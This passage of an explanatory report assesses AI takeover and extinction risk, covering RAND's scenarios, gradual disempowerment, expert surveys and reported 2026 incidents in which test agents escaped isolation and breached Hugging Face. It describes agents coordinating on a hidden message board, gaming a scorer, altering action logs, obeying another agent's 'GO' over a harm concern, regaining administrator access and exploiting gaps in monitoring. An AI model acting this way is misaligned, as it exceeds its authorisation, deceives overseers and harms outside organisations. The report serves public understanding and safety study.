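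Carlsmith replies that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. A more capable system is better at predicting which lies those are, so warnings could become rarer as they become more important. He adds that developers may release a system even when they know it is unreliable, because a competitor will otherwise release one first. He compares this to climate change, where emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

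But he doesn't claim that people always ignore warnings. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and societies have so far held back from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some systems. Whether that happens in time depends mainly on how quickly AI improves.

The evidence has grown since Carlsmith wrote. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, but to take over, systems would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents' behaviour counts against the view that power-seeking is pure speculation, but it doesn't show that a system would pursue power consistently for years, as Bostrom's scenario requires.

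### What RAND found an AI would need

In 2025 RAND tested the physical step much more concretely. For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways an AI could kill every human. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

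The RAND report concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread. It found extinction through an engineered pandemic plausible but hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Mass production of extremely strong greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to cause it.

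On any of the three routes, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the key cyber-physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He says the idea that AI could kill everyone is not absurd, but that doing it would be immensely difficult.

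A takeover would require less than this. An AI could seek control without aiming for extinction, and if it left people alive, it could rely on them for maintenance. It would still need machines to act through and people who would help it or fail to intervene. RAND's result is therefore more relevant to whether a takeover would end in extinction than to whether people could lose control. Carlsmith thinks that people permanently losing power would very likely be a catastrophe, even if billions survived.

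RAND's conclusion that extinction would require intent is also based on only three scenarios, all deliberate attacks. None of them covers another possibility that worries Bostrom, in which an AI with no hostility towards people takes the land and energy they need to live.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects that, once people had lost control, the AI could take as long as it needed to reach the last survivors. This reasonably answers the problem of isolated communities, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control and can keep it, which is the assumption most in need of evidence.

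### Chips, power and repair

The need for maintainers is probably the most practical obstacle on RAND's list. AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. In one version of the pandemic scenario, an AI uses drones to spread a pathogen. RAND expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable. The attack would therefore disable the AI as well.

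One reply to the objection that an AI would need human workers is that a patient AI would keep people at work until machines could replace them. The timing of a takeover would then depend on robots. RAND warns in a separate paper that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. But robots wear out, and the factories that build them depend on other factories for chips, metals and power. To do without people, an AI would need machines that could maintain that whole supply chain, which a fleet of hijacked delivery robots could not do.

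Until then, the people who run the chain have some leverage, provided they know what is going on. A technician who replaces a fan in a data centre usually can't tell whose program the server is running. If an AI earned money and rented its servers through a company that looked ordinary, its suppliers could keep it running for years without suspecting anything. The AI's dependence on humans would then protect people only if someone noticed and could cut off the supplies.

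### Slow adoption and the limits of power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They say that inventing new methods, turning them into products and spreading those products each happen on their own timescale. Where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly and want proof. Narayanan also stresses the large gap between models and products. An AI that scores well in a test may still be of little use to a water company.

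Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't bring control over the world by itself, since control also takes access, resources and permission. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They also think an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early, when little was at stake. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb failures it can't predict.

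The treacherous turn answers the point about minor jobs, since a deceptive system would do those well. But it applies only to a system with the foresight and motive to deceive, and the argument that a system would have them is as uncertain as before. A more practical reply is that if a plant's controllers are already on a network, an AI that breaks into them doesn't need the operator to adopt it.

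Slow adoption still limits what an intruder can do after breaking in. A city with few robots, for example, has few for an AI to seize. The objection is therefore much stronger against a sudden takeover of the physical world than against a takeover of digital systems, which are already connected. It gets weaker as companies automate, and they may automate faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Carlsmith expects less cautious companies to automate first and put pressure on the rest.

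### Control handed over piece by piece

That pressure is the main mechanism in a rival account of how people could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do the work. This would not require a rogue AI that deceives people, hides copies of itself or breaks into a plant.

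According to this argument, economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. If AI replaces workers, they lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens.

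Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the change. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. Fewer people will train for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer will be able to do it, and replacing them will look even more sensible. Companies that profit from this can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Parts of society that might have checked one another would then all push in the same direction.

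Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or public payments while AI makes most of the decisions. The economy grows, so the loss of control is easy to miss. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer pay for basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. That could end in human extinction without the deliberate attacks that RAND studied.

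Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes the gradual route because he counts only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking. The gradual route could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, so solving the technical alignment problem would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise traces gradual loss of control to many systems acting at once rather than to one defining event. Much of the remedy it describes lies outside the laboratory, in managing how society adopts AI and keeping people's basic needs secure.

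The gradual account also has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and voters who fail to redistribute the gains, even while they still have the vote and can see their incomes falling. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the redistribution would have to be on an unprecedented scale, while the political power to demand it would be shrinking. No country has yet run without human labour, so there is no case to check this against. But the first steps, such as companies dropping human review to save time, are easier to observe than Bostrom's covert phase.

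The two routes can also combine. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, a contributor to the work on gradual disempowerment says that human extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually. Suppose a water company's AI agent runs the pumps well for ten years, and the company stops training operators because it no longer needs them. If an AI then took over the controllers in the eleventh year, the valves could still be turned by hand, but nobody left at the company would know which ones to turn.

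## How likely experts think it is

The 1992 definition of a wild card gave no figure for its probability. In 1994 the futurist John Rockfellow put it below one in ten. Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% is under that limit, while his later estimate is more than 10%, but these are one person's figures. Surveys of larger groups have produced medians from 0.08% to 70%, which vary mostly because the questions concern different disasters and different periods.

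### Extinction or permanent loss of power

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers varied widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

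AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean is probably the better measure of how much opinion changed.

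The question also covers more than a takeover, since a pandemic that people started with AI's help would count too. When AI Impacts asked about dangers over the next thirty years, 46% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for AI making false information easier to spread.

### Disasters that most people would survive

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks about more precisely defined disasters. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, tried to persuade one another. Kauk notes that the superforecasters' estimates of existential risk from AI were still about ten times lower than the specialists'.

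The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers FRI's survey round of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They did so for two scenarios for 2030, one where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

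| Outcome | Who answered | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers, October 2023 | No date | 5% |
| The same | AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | 10% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is slow | FRI experts, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | FRI experts, 2026 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
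| AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | FRI experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2050 | 70% |
| The same | General public, 2026 | 2050 | 35% |

For the smallest disaster in the table, panellists most often thought of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires an AI that resists its owners. Experts gave a 25% chance that such a disaster, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

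A separate panel of 272 experts gave a similar result. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked them about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged every one more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the result as a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years without further safeguards.

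None of these surveys gives a figure for the likelihood that AI systems escape control, do great damage and then come back under control. Even statements about loss of control are easily reported as statements about extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement gives no percentage and does not mention extinction, although the headline does.

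### Why the numbers are so far apart

Small changes in a question's wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but even odds only by 2098 that machines could take over every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

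FRI has also had to correct its wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* concerns a question in which experts predicted how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress. FRI first presented their answers as the probability of each pace, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. FRI maintained that its main findings stood.

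The time frame of an estimate matters just as much. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the cumulative risk would reach about 54% by 2100, so his claim is far stronger than the researchers' undated 10%. The summary above the article shortens his time frame to "this decade". Survey respondents seem less sensitive to dates. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (IFLScience) reports that in 2023 the typical answer was also 5% when the extinction question was limited to 100 years. Perhaps respondents expected any such disaster to come within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

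Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50% before the speakers began. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of the large AI laboratories, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two of their estimates of the chance of human extinction, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving and at least 10% from Neel Nanda. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

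The AI Impacts sample may lean towards sceptics, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. In 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at those companies. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, so its respondents may also be unusually interested in the subject.

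Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can't be checked against a past frequency, as an insurer can check its estimate of house fires against last year's fires. A forecaster's good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to AI takeovers. Asking AI systems doesn't provide an independent check either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written.

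The main surveys also predate the incidents of summer 2026. A newer survey, conducted in early October, covered only 103 researchers and was worded less precisely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not plausible at all. These answers are hard to convert into probabilities, since a respondent could find the risk very plausible and still put the odds at one in twenty.

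### Faster progress than experts expected

Each new AI Impacts survey has brought forward the date by which respondents expect machines to outperform people at every task. In 2016, respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2061. By December 2024 the date was 2042, so the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. Most of the shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved from 2059 to 2047, according to Portfolio. Revisions that always go the same way suggest that earlier respondents underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters may not correct for this, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that superforecasters and experts tend to forecast similar levels of progress, though the reasons forecasters give often conflict.

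The revisions are a good reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress row of FRI's catastrophe forecasts, where the figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high, but they don't show that a takeover will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates an AI's capability, its influence over real operations and the failure of controls from extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI might design better pumps than any engineer without having access to one, or it might gain access and lose it when staff cut the connection. As in Carlsmith's calculation, several later steps would still have to happen.

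FRI's panellists disagreed about those later steps. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. But optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

### What people in the industry expect

People at AI companies speak of much shorter periods. Insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expect a major incident within six to twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI-driven botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could take over the entire internet in the coming months. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a major risk factor in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation.

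These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the scenario is. Curi's insiders are anonymous, and the account doesn't give odds or define a major incident. The prospectus is even weaker evidence, because companies list even remote dangers there to protect themselves against investor lawsuits. The companies also have an interest in warning that AI could seize the internet, since this advertises how powerful their products are and may win them influence over the rules that follow. But such warnings could equally scare off customers and invite restrictions, so self-interest doesn't prove them false.

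The insiders' forecast can be checked, because it will have been wrong if no major incident has occurred by October 2027. FRI's experts gave an implied 15% chance of an event with fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, so they would be surprised if the insiders were right about an event that large. The insiders may have something smaller in mind.

### Where the one-in-ten threshold falls

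Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, and not all of them are wild cards by Rockfellow's threshold. Deviations do not qualify because they have already happened and did little damage, as when agents wiped a database or made an unwanted purchase.

The closest forecast for a bounded loss of control is FRI's 62% by 2050. It is a poor substitute because it includes accidents and human attacks in which no AI escapes control, and leaves out incidents without deaths that cost between $1.4 billion and $100 billion. For the probability of a bounded loss to stay below 10% by 2050, no more than about one in six of the events FRI describes can involve one, even before counting the cheaper incidents. That may be true, but it isn't a safe assumption for planning. The forecast for all such events over five years is only about 15%, so a figure below 10% is much easier to defend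 over that period. A bounded loss can therefore be a wild card in a company's five-year plan but an ordinary risk for a water works that has to last until 2050.

The wild-card label fits strict loss of control best, but the fit is borderline. The researchers' median of 10% is right at the threshold, and 51% of them gave at least 10%. But their question had no deadline and included disasters without a rogue AI. FRI's experts reached 10% only for 2100, only with rapid progress, and for a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive. Their question left out a permanent takeover without mass death, so the true figure for strict loss could be higher than theirs. For the next decade, most of the survey evidence still points to a probability below 10%, and Hubinger's estimate is the clearest exception.

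### Acting on a 1% event

An event can be improbable and still be worth preparing for. Suppose a water company believes there is a 1% chance that an AI will seize its pump controllers in the next five years and cause $400 million in damage. The expected loss is 1% of $400 million, or $4 million. If hand-operated valves and trained staff would halve the damage, they would cut the expected loss by $2 million. If they cost $500,000, the company should pay for them.

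The valves are worth their price only if the company's risk is at least 0.25%, and nobody can measure that risk. FRI's median estimates for a global AI catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%, depending on the pace of progress. That is a different event, but if the company's own risk is equally uncertain, the valves would be worth buying only at the high end of the range.

The $4 million figure is also only an average. The company will lose either nothing or $400 million, and the larger loss may bankrupt it. This is a reason to spend more than the average alone would justify, much as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

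Multiplying probability by loss stops giving useful answers when the loss is human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction justifies spending $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion risk justifies $80 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and the same calculation would justify a budget against any other imaginable cause of extinction. A comment published with Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, an effort to make it far less likely. That is reasonable advice for a government that can restrict AI development. A water company can't noticeably change those odds, and the size of the loss gives it no reason to install valves that would be useless against a worldwide takeover.

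The company can also count the other emergencies in which the valves would help. Suppose ransomware has a 10% chance of stopping the pumps over the same five years, and a stoppage would cost $10 million. If the valves halved that damage, they would save $500,000 on average, enough to pay for them even if the chance of an AI attack is zero.

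## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The case is unusually well documented because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published an account.

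Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. Two staff members from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

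### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products. It relied instead on isolation, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

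The isolation failed in both respects. On 8 July some agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, creating what METR calls an unsanctioned message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, and those that did were usually stuck. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. There were 198 such tasks, and some are probably impossible.

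| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board and reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 join the attack |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers; many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
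| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test from running at all |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first command on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and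 datasets, and OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

The break-in involved two OpenAI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in a version with safeguards that the test version lacked.

### Why the agents attacked

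The two August reports explain the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool the scorer.

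METR's explanation fits the events better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that most agents already had the right flag and that some had had it for days. If their only goal had been to get the flag, they could have stopped. The check they were guarding against did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

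The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were outside their task. One noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part in the attack, though some only briefly.

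The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small-scale tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two are describing different records. Both agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR saw no reasoning by the agents about deceiving people.

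METR's evidence also has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, although METR says that the text notes any important redactions. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The main numbers are probably sound because they come from a copy of the message board itself, but the percentages that depend on an AI system's interpretation of an agent's intentions are less certain.

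### Who noticed and how it ended

Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort its security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. RAND's players had similarly asked for an AI that defenders could use during an attack.

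Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was behind the attack, but not which model it was or who owned it. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, partly by chance, the companies learned that the agents were OpenAI's and that they had both been investigating the same incident. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already done so in response to its own break-in.

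Attribution was much easier here than in RAND's exercise, because the owner was looking for the cause, kept detailed logs and was willing to share what it found. A government that suspected a rival state could not count on any of this.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that they had also gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents found a new route the next day. OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not understand what the message board meant.

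The attack ended in stages. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the start of 12 July, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. But agents were still active inside OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a cluster of servers there. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

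OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The next day its responders blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had shut down all known work on the research model's family, but they did not find the last version still in use until 29 July, when they shut that down too. The models were running on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

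### Broken barriers and missing ones

The other incidents of 2026 are less well documented. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had tested the isolation, and the agents got through it by finding flaws that nobody had known about. In other cases, people had set up the test wrongly, so there was no working barrier for the agents to get past.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Because the test environment was open, these break-ins are weaker evidence about whether a model can escape a closed one. They still show that a model set to attack a practice target may attack a real one if it can reach it. Mistakes in settings files are also much more common than undiscovered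 flaws.

Public reports leave some of the incidents partly unexplained. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked a national health database in Australia while doing research, but does not explain what limits the agent was under. In October, an AI security tool called ARTEX, which an outside researcher was testing, took customer data from the American software company WorkOS. According to the Hungarian news report *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (Origo, 2026), nobody has published how the tool left its test environment. It could reach the data because WorkOS had left an old internal application open to the internet, which is an ordinary security lapse. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and deleted the data. The case matters because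 it took only one person with an AI tool, not a large laboratory.

Many more incidents have had little or no publicity. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, though a notification does not necessarily mean a break-in. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", which suggests that a good part of these cases involved weak barriers or none. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and said that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

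Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that in half of them, at least 70 days passed between the agent's first action and the disclosure, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has a reason to publicise them, but the cases above confirm its complaint about missing details.

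### How much control was lost

Stix and colleagues proposed a scale on which a bounded loss of control starts at about $1.4 billion of damage. None of these incidents is known to have come near that, so all of them count as deviations, the same class as an agent that buys something without asking. Because that class is so broad, the table ranks the better-documented cases by what the agents reached and how hard it was to stop them, starting with the mildest.

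| Incident | Barrier | What the agents reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model, September | Misconfigured | Limited internet access | OpenAI stopped the run |
| WorkOS, October | Not made public | Customers' contact details and messages | The download had finished before staff noticed, five days after the first access |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Misconfigured | Systems at three organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
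| Hugging Face, July | Working, with unknown flaws | Hugging Face's production servers and private data, and a research cluster at OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI had shut down every known version of the model by 29 July |

Even the Hugging Face case was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It does fit the European Commission's wording quite well, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents for at least eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, mainly because it did not know what they were doing.

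It is also doubtful that the agents were rogue. The accounts describe them getting round obstacles to finish a task, and they stopped when OpenAI stopped the runs. However, they did act against the will of everyone responsible for them, and when OpenAI closed one route they looked for another.

### What the companies changed

After the incident, OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also halted part of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside security evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for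 several weeks.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and automated monitors now read that reasoning in all of OpenAI's training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. No such monitors were running during the July tests, where they would have found plenty of evidence. The agents discussed cheating quite openly, even while altering the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why they seemed to assume that nobody would read their reasoning. The monitors could become less useful if later models learn to expect that their reasoning will be read.

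The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's findings that the agents discovered more previously unknown flaws, got out of their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

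In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other groups examine its internal models and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

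In September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The improvements described in that article are defences against rivals who copy the models' reasoning, so they don't show whether the new models stay within their limits better than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

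By December 2026, training had restarted and a newer model had replaced the shelved one. The monitoring and tighter network rules are the changes meant to last.

### Ordinary security failures or something new

One reading is that these events exposed companies' carelessness. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) sums up this view, and the evidence for it is strong. OpenAI ran models trained to be persistent, without their usual safeguards, on tasks that could not be solved. Its staff then saw but misjudged several warning signs. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some employees had complained about lax security since before ChatGPT, though they were worried about spies and other outsiders rather than escaping agents. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production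 engineers to security work, which suggests that it had a lot to fix.

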